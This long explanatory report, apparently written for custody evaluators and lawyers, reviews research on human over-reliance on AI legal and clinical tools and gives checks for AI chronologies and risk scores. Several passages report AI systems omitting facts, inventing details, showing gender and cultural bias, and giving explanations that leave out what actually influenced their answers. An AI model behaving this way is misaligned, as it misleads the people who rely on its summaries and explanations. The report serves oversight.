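Physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong one, but almost always kept their own answer when they saw no such support. No passage could have established the wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the specific evidence needed to settle the question, and that the physicians did not reliably tell the difference.

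Readers still had good reason to trust an answer more when a citation supported it. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when most did not.

The study does not prove that the citations caused the deference. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already half persuaded by it may have been readier to see support for it. Some changes may also have come from thinking again, since six of the 23 abandoned answers were, by subtraction, ones that CORA had confirmed.

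The self-reliance figures are based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from about 17% to 53%, well below the range for physicians who saw no support, which starts at 79%. The difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a source's reputation cannot explain the result. A judge reading an AI memo, however, sees which court decided each case, and a senior court's name might make a weak citation more persuasive.

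### Law students with cited recommendations

Worledge and colleagues studied a legal task and found less cause for concern. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases filed in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff often have to find defects that no opponent will point out.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment after unaided review. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. A fair test of AI in court has to compare its mistakes with those that human reviewers make.

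The researchers worked with the court's judges and staff to build an AI tool called the Default Assistant. It checks the filings against seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim is within the time limit. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations from the filings. Before the language model writes its explanation, software looks for each quotation in the original filings and discards any it can't find. The user can then open the page with the quotation highlighted.

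The 66 law students first had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with a court research attorney. The training covered the legal requirements and gave students practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases, and both groups used the same checklist. The researchers scored the decisions against labels that at least two of three trained law student annotators had agreed on.

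Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The gains were largest where the evidence was scattered over many pages. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and the time limit, and from 86% to 95% on the balance owed when the original creditor wrote off the debt. It rose only from 90% to 91% on whether the creditor had asked for more than its complaint allowed.

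To look for over-reliance, the researchers counted how many of the assistant's wrong recommendations the assisted students had corrected, and compared this with how many of the same points the unassisted students had got right. The assisted students generally did slightly worse, which suggests some undue deference, but they still caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The differences involved only a few cases per requirement.

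The two rates defined above can't be calculated from these figures, because no student answered a question alone before seeing the recommendation. The study only allows comparisons between groups and can't show which students gave up a right answer.

Assisted students were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians using CORA were no more accurate than CORA alone. The students' result is the kind we would hope for from human oversight, with people and the tool catching each other's mistakes.

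### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that AI with citations made people more accurate on average. Their results seem to differ on what happens when the AI is wrong, probably partly because the tasks were different. If the assistant gives a date of last payment and quotes the sentence in the complaint that states it, a student can check the date by reading one line. A physician who reads a textbook passage still has to decide whether it applies to the patient, and can get that wrong. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistants may help most with tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one.

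The students had also practised on defective cases and had a checklist in front of them. The physicians had no comparable training, and their invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers or citations would be wrong.

The results also depend on how each team analysed its data. Chanda and colleagues separated the wrong answers that seemed supported from those that didn't, and found the problem in the first group. Worledge and colleagues didn't report that split. If the students were misled mainly when a wrong recommendation came with a plausible quotation, the overall figure wouldn't show it, so the two studies may conflict less than their headline results suggest.

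Conditions in the student trial were favourable in other ways. Students had ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff have, and the whole session lasted four hours. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance could develop over weeks or months of use, and they plan a year-long study with the court. However, court staff have far more experience of these cases than the students did, which could help them spot wrong recommendations. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each affects over-reliance.

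Custody work includes both kinds of task. Checking the date of a missed visit against a school email is much like checking the date of a last payment. Deciding whether a year of text messages shows coercive control is closer to the physicians' task. An AI tool could link to ten genuine messages and still be wrong about the pattern, and a reader who opened all ten links might feel that she had checked the tool's conclusion.

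### Other experiments with legal professionals

Most research on legal AI does not measure how often lawyers give up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys the small peer-reviewed literature and instead finds studies of hallucinations in general models, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and citation verification. These studies help lawyers judge a product.

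Experiments with law students have often measured speed and quality. Worledge and colleagues describe one, by Nielsen and others, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is only one experiment, but it gives courts some reason to prefer a tool that directs the judge to passages in the file over one that replaces the file with a summary.

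*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment with working judges, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to different combinations of AI access and training. This design makes the study more useful for choosing remedies than for measuring undue deference.

### Judges who override risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of risk scores in pretrial release, sentencing and parole, mostly in the United States. They conclude that judges often override the scores, that the scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

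Their strongest evidence comes from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate risks such as a defendant failing to appear in court. In the first randomised field trial of such a score, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They were neither too harsh nor too lenient about reoffending at a significantly different rate than in cases decided without the score.

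An order that matches an AI's recommendation is not in itself evidence of deference, and neither is a 70% agreement rate. Researchers also can't easily calculate self-reliance from court records, which rarely show what the judge thought before seeing the AI's recommendation and can't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

The trial's null result also comes from only one judge using one tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges", but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), which used data from the trial in simulations, reports that only one took part. The judge worked in Dane County, Wisconsin, and saw the score only in even-numbered cases.

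Raji and Liu argue that the alternating design may have affected the result. Judges like to treat cases consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half of them may choose to ignore it in all of them. In one of their models, a judge starts following the score only after it has appeared in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, but showing it in every case could produce strong deference. They also model judges who follow a score less after seeing it make mistakes, or after it labels too many people high risk. These models describe how judges might behave, and the Dane County trial can't show which is right.

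Evidence from Virginia shows that risk scores can change judges' decisions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in which judges had used a risk tool. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Stevenson and Doleac, also on Virginia, which found that judges frequently departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time. The findings are compatible because a score can change the average sentence even if many judges reject it in individual cases.

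Overriding a score can be a mistake. In Stevenson and Doleac's study, departures from the advice were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, a minority of whom outperformed the algorithm. Those who did were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well. In terms of the two rates, overriding a wrong score keeps self-reliance high, while overriding a correct score because of an address is under-reliance.

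The scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A judge with other relevant information may therefore have good reason to disagree with a score, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence of whether she relied on the scores appropriately.

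The review also leaves out tools that summarise documents or search for law, whose outputs family judges are more likely to see. When judges override a risk score, they usually have other information about the defendant, but they may have little else to compare an AI chronology with if they start from it.

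## Checking whether the AI had the complete record

Someone who starts from an AI chronology can't tell from the text how much of the file the tool processed. Eight steps help to find the gaps:

1. List what should be in the file.
2. Get a list of what the tool received.
3. Compare the two lists.
4. Ask what the tool could not read, including scans, handwriting, audio and other languages.
5. Ask what it retrieved for this answer.
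6. Check the dates.
7. Open the source of each fact that matters.
8. Look for what is missing.

The eight steps follow a document's path through the tool because material can be lost at five points: nobody may upload it, text recognition may misread it, the tool may cut it off at an input limit, the search may not retrieve it, or the model may leave it out of the summary. No study appears to have tested the eight steps together. The support for them comes from how the tools work and from the errors that researchers have measured.

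### Compare the file with what the tool received

In the relocation case, the evaluator should base her list of records on the case itself rather than on the folder she uploaded. If the mother says she once called the police in another state, the police record of that call belongs on the list even if nobody has requested it yet.

The list of what the tool received should come from the software's own log, with page counts. Asking a chatbot whether it has read everything is a poor substitute, because the model generates that answer like any other text. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) tested AI summaries of American civil rights lawsuits and also built a tool with a function that lists every document in a case with its type and length.

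In this invented comparison, the tool received 490 of the 600 pages.

| Document | Pages in the file | Pages the tool received |
|---|---|---|
| Court papers and affidavits | 80 | 80 |
| School and medical records | 130 | 130 |
| Text messages | 290 | 240 |
| Police and child protection records | 60 | 0 |
| Handwritten interview notes | 40 | 40 |

Nobody uploaded the police and child protection records. The tool also dropped 50 pages of messages, probably because the document exceeded a size limit. If it cut them from the end, the missing messages are the most recent ones, which may matter most in deciding where the children should live now. When a case was too long for a model, Dou and colleagues deliberately removed text from the end of every document, which is often where the conclusions of a judgment or an expert's report are.

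A lawyer who receives an AI summary from the other side should ask for the same list. The mother's lawyer, for example, may have uploaded only her client's documents. The summary could then be accurate about each document and still give only the mother's account.

### Ask what the tool could not read

Text recognition software turns an image of a page into text that a model can process. If the copy is faint or a stamp covers a date, the software can get characters wrong and change 3 May to 8 May. Handwriting is even harder to recognize. If the software finds no text on a page, a text search will miss that page, and the AI's answer won't show that it was missed.

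In phone screenshots, the position or colour of a message often shows who sent it. If the extracted text loses that information, the tool may name the mother as the sender of a threat the father made.

Worledge and colleagues studied Los Angeles debt files that mixed digital text and scanned images. They tried several text recognition products and checked the results for ten cases by hand before choosing one. An evaluator can do a smaller check by picking the least legible pages in the file, asking the tool for the text it extracted from them, and comparing that text with the pages.

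She should also ask how the tool handles other languages. A search for the English word "school" may not find a message about "la escuela".

Audio has to be transcribed first, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI transcripts of custody or social work interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed British social workers but did not measure accuracy. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's view that current approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch".

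The nearest figures come from medicine, where AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion audit of three commercial scribes. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. The rate fell to 24.8% when the auditors excluded invented identity details and dates, which a patient record would normally have supplied. Both figures combine transcription and drafting mistakes, so neither is a transcription error rate.

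Two of the three scribes also described a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, recording what the patient said as if the doctor had found it. A similar error in a custody file could present a father's description of his flat over the phone as something the evaluator had seen herself.

### Ask what it retrieved for this answer

A tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation may hold every page of the record but pass only a few to the model for each answer. The number of passages varies by product. JudgeGPT, the assistant that researchers gave to Pakistani trial judges in a randomised trial, is a useful example because its developers have published its settings.

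Mehmood and colleagues measure text in tokens, the fragments a language model processes, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. JudgeGPT retrieves ten passages of about 1,000 tokens each. Its models can process at most 128,000 tokens at once, which the researchers equate with about 250 pages. This limit, called the context window, also has to cover the recent conversation.

Applied to a 600-page custody file, those settings give:

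- 128,000 ÷ 250 = about 512 tokens per page
- 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 tokens, or about 20 pages
- 20 ÷ 600 = about 3% of the file

The model would generate its answer without the other 97%. Pasting in the whole file wouldn't work either, because 600 pages are about 307,000 tokens, more than twice the model's context window.

JudgeGPT doesn't search custody files. It searches 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, and ten passages may be plenty for finding a rule of law. Other tools hold far more. Some models accept a million tokens, or about 1,950 pages at the same rate, so the whole file would fit three times over. Because an answer doesn't reveal the settings behind it, the user has to ask the supplier or the court's technical staff:

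- How many passages does the tool retrieve for each question, and how long are they?
- How large is the context window, and what happens to text that exceeds it?
- Does the tool search by keyword, by meaning or both?
- Can it display the passages it used for this answer?

Retrieval works best when the answer sits on one or two pages, such as the date the mother filed her application. A chronology depends on the whole file, and so does the question of whether the file contains any record of a police visit. If the tool retrieves 20 pages and answers that there is no such record, the answer may be true only of those 20 pages.

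The search method also affects what the AI finds in the record. JudgeGPT ranks passages by keywords. On a custody file, the same method could miss a message about a bank card when the question is about "financial control", because the two share no words. The evaluator should repeat the search using the family's own words.

Retrieving only a few pages can be enough if the developers have prepared for the question. The Default Assistant for debt cases retrieved either four or ten pages for each question, from files that averaged about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues found that it rarely missed relevant pages in the cases they used to develop it, but they had written a search query for each legal requirement and refined it on those same cases. A question that an evaluator improvises about a family has not been tested in this way.

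A large context window doesn't guarantee that the model uses everything in it. Dou and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, on cases of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Its checklist score, which reflects both coverage and accuracy, was about 10% lower on the longest cases than on the shortest. The 600-page custody file would fall within that range of lengths.

### Check the dates and open the sources

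AI summaries can put real events at the wrong time. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined summaries of 31 recorded calls between doctors. Two summaries listed events in the wrong order. Several times, a drug was listed as already given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found two summaries that gave a patient's interim plan as the follow-up plan.

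In a custody file, an AI tool can easily mistake a proposed handover for one that took place, or an interim order for the order in force. The evaluator should check the date of each important event separately from the date of the document that mentions it, and look for later orders. She should also find the date of the newest document the tool received. A gap of several months in the chronology may mean that little happened in the family during that time, or that nobody uploaded a bundle of documents.

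Few people have time to check every sentence against its source, so the evaluator should check the facts that matter most: those the parents dispute, those that bear on a factor in the best interests standard, and those that would change the recommendation if they were wrong. For each one, the evaluator should open the original page and read the text around the quoted passage. If the fact comes from an interview, the source to check is the recording. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that changed a patient's heart valve disease from "moderate" to "severe". A reader who checked only whether the record mentioned the disease would have missed the error.

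### Look for what is missing

Readers can check what a summary says by opening its sources, but a fact the summary omits has no link to open. In most of the available studies, summaries omitted facts more often than they invented them.

The most direct legal evidence comes from the American lawsuits, where Dou and colleagues compared AI summaries of 100 cases with summaries by legal experts. They used a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 55% of the checklist details that the experts had included. Its instructions contained the checklist, and even the longest cases fitted in its context window, so the input limit can't explain the omissions. Models did well on simple items such as the filing date and badly on rare ones such as settlements and related cases. All 12 models date from 2025, and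 newer ones may omit less.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models, including the newer GPT-5.4, on Korean judgments and court papers. It gave them prepared statements, some of which left out a legally essential element, and asked whether each was correct. GPT-5.4 scored 0.533 on the omission items and 0.933 on the hallucination items, where 1 is perfect. One smaller model accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. The models did not write the statements, so the scores measure how well they recognise omissions, not how often they make them.

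In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two doctors reviewed possible omissions in AI summaries of 25 hospital stays. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one doctor accepted. They reviewed only the ten strongest candidates that the researchers' software found for each stay, so the true number may be higher.

Lin and colleagues also cite two earlier evaluations. In one, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries of patient charts. These counts appear to come from ten physicians' free-text feedback, so they would leave out anything the physicians didn't notice. In the other, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

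Some published rates look much lower because researchers count by sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 12,999 sentences. At that omission rate, 100 sentences would yield three or four omissions. A supplier who quotes a low error rate should therefore explain what was counted.

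People also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, reviewers rated the AI summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had not omitted important information. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A custody evaluator's own summary of the file would also have gaps, but she would have seen the pages she left out.

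Asking a second AI tool whether anything is missing doesn't help much. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error and asked AI checkers to score both. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers gave the flawed note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Fox works for an AI company, Composo, so independent replication would be valuable.

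The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

An evaluator can use the same approach. Before reading the AI chronology, she can list what it should cover, such as each allegation, each reported incident, each of the children's schools and homes, and every earlier order. She then looks for each item in the chronology and, if it isn't there, in the file. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which reviewing physicians caught planted omissions at roughly the same rate as other planted errors, so people may be better at this than the AI checkers were.

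Giving the AI the record in smaller portions also helps. Dou and colleagues found that going through a case in sections and extracting checklist items from each raised coverage by an average of 28 percentage points over the top models' summaries. Some of that gain may be because extracted lists are longer. For a custody file, the evaluator could ask for a separate list of events from each document and combine the lists herself.

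She can also read a random sample of pages and check whether the chronology includes the important facts on them. If 30 of the 600 pages contain an important fact that the tool left out, a sample of 30 pages has about a 79% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95³⁰). But if only one crucial page is missing from the chronology, the same size sample has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling gives a rough idea of the chronology's quality but can't replace reading the central documents in full.

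Custody professionals may eventually use software that flags omissions. Lin and colleagues built hospital software that uses clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences belong in a new summary. A custody version trained on old evaluation reports would rarely flag missing evidence of control over money if the evaluators had rarely mentioned it.

### Ask what data went into a risk score

For a risk score, completeness depends on the data about the family and on the past cases that the developers used to build the tool. In Pennsylvania, for example, child protection call screeners use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect. A custody file may include an investigation that followed one of these scores, even though the tool isn't a custody tool.

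The tool has been in use since August 2016. In late October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described it as part of the county's screening process. The score draws on administrative records combined in the county's data warehouse. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) reported that there were hundreds of data elements and that the second version launched in December 2018.

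An evaluator who receives a score should ask which fields were blank for this family and how the tool treated them. Some tools count a blank as "no", while others fill in an average or use a separate category for unknown values. Suppose a tool adds two points for each arrest and counts a blank as zero. If it has no access to another state's records, a father with three arrests there gets no points, while a mother with one local arrest gets two and looks like the riskier parent.

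**Families with more public records.** Administrative data tend to cover services that public bodies provide or pay for. A parent's drug treatment may therefore appear in the data if it took place at a public clinic, but not if the parent paid for it privately. The score can then partly reflect who uses public services. The evaluator should ask which agencies supplied the records and whether those records would cover both parents equally.

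*Incident 502*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, describes an American Civil Liberties Union analysis which found that the Allegheny tool led to investigations of Black families at higher rates and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. The county points to an independent ethical analysis, which found the tool appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Both findings can be true because a tool can be more accurate overall and still overstate the risk for some families.

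**Outcomes recorded only for some cases.** The county's web page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defined it more narrowly as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the report. A removal order enters the data only if the authorities learn about the family, pursue the case and persuade a judge. A child who suffers unreported harm may count as safe. Families that agencies already watch closely have more chances of a recorded removal, so the score may partly predict official attention.

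An evaluator should ask exactly what outcome the AI predicts, over what period, and how the developers treated families whose outcome they could not observe. A parent's lawyer can then point out that a prediction of court-ordered removal is little help in deciding which of two homes would be better for the child.

She should also ask who has validated the tool. The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026) summarises a 2025 review in which Bull and colleagues examined 11 studies of machine learning models for child protection. They rated the risk of bias in every study as high or unclear, meaning that flaws in the research may have distorted its results. Only four of the models accounted for fairness between groups.

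## Checking whether culture and family dynamics were weighed

An AI tool can process a whole custody file and still produce a wrong assessment of the family, because some of what a judge must weigh is hard to see in the documents. Checking for this takes some knowledge of how families differ and a few small experiments on the tool.

### What the file may not show

Coercive control may appear in a file in words that sound caring. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) note in *Same violence, different answer* that a partner who wants to track someone's location usually cites love, worry or protection. For example, a father who asks for the mother's location twenty times a week may end every message with "just want to know you're safe".

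A child's reluctance to visit a parent can also have different causes. A child who says "I don't want to go to Dad's" may fear him, may have absorbed her mother's anger, or may miss her swimming class whenever she goes. Professionals disagree strongly about how often one parent's influence is the cause, so an AI summary shouldn't name a cause that nobody has investigated.

If a grandmother collects the children from school every day, an AI summary may present this as a sign that the father is absent. The family may see it as ordinary childcare, and the children could lose someone important if the custody order leaves her out.

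Norms about discipline and emotional expression affect how parents come across. A mother who grew up believing that feelings are private may tell an evaluator very little about how much she loves her son. But hitting children isn't harmless just because a family believes it is normal. The evaluator has to understand the norm and still assess its effect on the child.

If an interpreter reduces a parent's long, hesitant answer to one short sentence, the parent sounds cold and certain in the interview transcript. An AI tool that processes only the English text can't detect the hesitation.

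A parent with insecure immigration status may have avoided the police for years, so a file without police reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. A disabled parent's file, by contrast, may contain many medical records but almost nothing about how the parent manages at home with help.

Language models have built-in assumptions about families. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) reviews experiments in which models typically defaulted to a Western or even American setting when prompted in English without mention of a culture. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites research in which models often described non-Western cultures as "traditional" but rarely described Western countries that way. A reader might not notice that word in a report about a family, but it can suggest that the family's habits are a problem to explain.

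Risk scores can include similar assumptions. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research on child welfare algorithms and reports that these algorithms focus on a family's deficits and neglect its strengths. Some use a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. A parent who fears officials, or who misunderstood a letter in English, could look uncooperative and therefore dangerous.

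### Mentioning a factor without weighing it

In December 2023, the child protection department in Victoria, Australia, reported that a worker had used ChatGPT to draft a court report about a young child. The parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the court report said the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

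The worker's manager reviewed and signed the report, and the department submitted it to the Children's Court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed the unusual language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and filed a replacement. The mistake didn't change the court's decision.

The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text. The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. These signs, which included American spelling and oddly elaborate sentences, do not prove that ChatGPT was used. The Commissioner found that the department had relied on general privacy and technology policies and had not taught staff how generative AI works. The Commissioner ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

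The report mentioned the doll's use, so it would have passed a checklist item on whether the risk appeared in the text. A better check is to find every place each serious fact appears and see whether the later passages are consistent with the earlier ones.

The worker used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may make this mistake less often. But in June 2026 Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. They gave seven AI systems a scripted message from a woman whose partner wanted to track her phone. She asked for help writing a letter apologising for refusing and taking all the blame. Qwen 3.6 Flash declined to write the letter in 96% of its English replies but only 25% of its Chinese ones, though the Chinese replies still described the situation as control. A custody recommendation can have the same flaw if it discusses coercive control and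 then proposes a schedule that requires the parents to negotiate every week.

Naming a culture in the question may not help much either. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) cites Kharchenko and colleagues, who found that models recognise that countries have different values but seldom adjust their answers to fit.

### Why the tool's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the tool how it reached its answer seems like an obvious remedy. However, the explanation may leave out what actually affected the answer.

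Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models chose A more often, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. In another experiment, models gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them with other details in the question.

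Many newer products use reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which, when such models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this research and reports that reasoning models have given substantially more faithful explanations than other models, although results vary by model and task.

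Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence. So if an explanation cites the grandmother's care but omits religion, that doesn't prove that her care affected the recommendation or that religion didn't. The evaluator can learn more by changing the input and comparing the answers.

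### Asking for the facts behind each factor

In this invented family, nine-year-old Leyla lives with her mother, Anna. Her father, Emre, wants more time with her. Emre's mother has looked after Leyla three afternoons a week since Leyla was three. She speaks Turkish with Leyla and takes her to mosque on Fridays. Leyla has told her teacher that she doesn't want to go to her father's on Fridays. Anna says Emre used to monitor her phone, and Emre says he was worried about her.

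The evaluator has a tool approved for confidential papers. She asks it how many nights a fortnight Leyla should spend with Emre. She asks for a number because numbers are easy to compare between tests, but she won't use it in her report. She then asks which facts in the file support its assessment of each factor, with page references.

| Factor | The tool's answer | What the evaluator finds in the file |
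|---|---|---|
| Leyla's wishes | She does not want to see her father | The teacher's note mentions only Fridays and gives no reason |
| Care by relatives | Extended family is available | The grandmother has cared for Leyla for six years; the tool cites no page |
| Control | There was some conflict over phone use | Emre demanded Anna's location in 11 messages; the tool cites one |

The comparison shows that the tool overstated Leyla's reluctance and described a main carer only vaguely. But no one can tell from the comparison how much any of these facts affected the number of nights. Even if the tool had cited the right pages for all three factors, it could still have weighed them poorly.

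### Changing one fact

The evaluator can test whether a fact affects the answer by changing that fact and asking again, which researchers call a counterfactual test. Here she replaces "mosque" with "church" throughout the file and changes nothing else. She runs each version ten times, using a new session each time, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Suppose the average is 4.1 nights with Emre in the mosque version and 5.6 in the church version, with a standard deviation of 0.8 nights in each set. The standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.36 nights. The 1.5-night gap is about four times the standard error, far more than chance variation between runs would normally produce. With only one run of each version, she could easily have seen no gap, or one twice as large.

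This result would show that religion changed the tool's answer for this file, but not which number is right for Leyla. Even without a gap, the tool could have treated the family's Turkish names or the grandmother's language as a disadvantage, because both stayed in the file. The altered file may also be less realistic, since a churchgoing grandmother who speaks Turkish is uncommon.

Some changes to the facts of a case should change the tool's answer. If the evaluator swaps which parent monitored the other's phone, a tool that gives weight to controlling behavior should change its answer. If she swaps only the words "mother" and "father", she should keep each parent's history of care attached to the same person so that she doesn't change two facts at once.

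Asking the tool directly about its values is a poor substitute for this test. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) notes that models may give curated answers to questionnaires that are obviously about culture. The researchers instead asked models for advice on personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and duty to one's parents, and rated how individualist or collectivist the advice was.

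### What name and gender swaps have found

The published test closest to custody work is a Czech study, *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a realistic divorce scenario and asked four models what share of parenting time each parent should have. They gave one parent a problem, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent, and then gave the same problem to the other parent. They called the parents Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in another. They tested nine problems, ran each combination 20 times, and got 2,494 usable answers.

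Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gaps. The table shows the average percentage of parenting time the model recommended for the parent with the problem.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards the other parent | 27 | 68 | 29 | 30 |
| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 29 | 70 | 34 | 65 |
| Regular intravenous drug use | 19 | 5 | 19 | 10 |

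For partner violence, the gap appears only when the parents have gendered names. For relocation, most of the gap remains even with neutral labels. Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so the model may have treated that parent as the main carer or inferred that Parent2 was the mother. For drug use, Eve did worse than Adam. Saying that the model favours mothers overall would hide these differences.

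The study has serious limits. Harašta and colleagues call the results preliminary and report no significance tests. The figures for Eve are also strange, since few people would give a violent parent two-thirds of the time. A recording error might explain them. If the researchers' program stored Adam's share in the runs where Eve was violent, her real average would be about 32%, close to the figure for neutral labels. This is hard to rule out because the researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful answers.

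Other models differed much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a violent Adam 23% and a violent Eve 24%. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a finding about one product applies to another, or to a later version of the same product.

*Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models asked to judge relationship disagreements favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, and men least.

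In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) tested whether gender affects how models recognise abuse. They took 475 online posts about relationship problems, rewrote each with every combination of male and female partners, and asked four models whether each version described partner violence. OpenAI's model answered yes for 16.2% of posts when a man mistreated a woman and 12.2% when a woman mistreated a man. For Gemini 3, the figures were 32.3% and 31.5%.

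The choice of model made more difference than the partners' gender. When both partners were women, OpenAI's model found violence in 14.8% of the posts and Llama 4 found it in 40.1% of the same posts. No experts had labelled the posts, so it is unclear which model was closer to the truth. Some caution is also warranted because the paper gives the OpenAI model two different names, and its Gemini figures for female couples and male couples are identical on every measure, which may be a mistake.

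The debt-case study by Worledge and colleagues found that defendants' names had almost no effect on the AI assistant's accuracy. They replaced the names in 155 cases with ones that people associate with men or women and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The average difference in accuracy between groups never exceeded 0.76 percentage points.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that the questions left little room for bias because they concerned facts and the assistant had to ground its answers in quotations from the filings. They contrast this with settings where people ask a model for subjective, open-ended opinions. A custody case involves both kinds of question, so finding no bias in answers about dates and addresses is weak evidence of how a tool will assess a parent's warmth. The researchers also changed only names, so they did not test whether other details, such as addresses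 or spending patterns, could affect the assistant's answers.

### Changing the language

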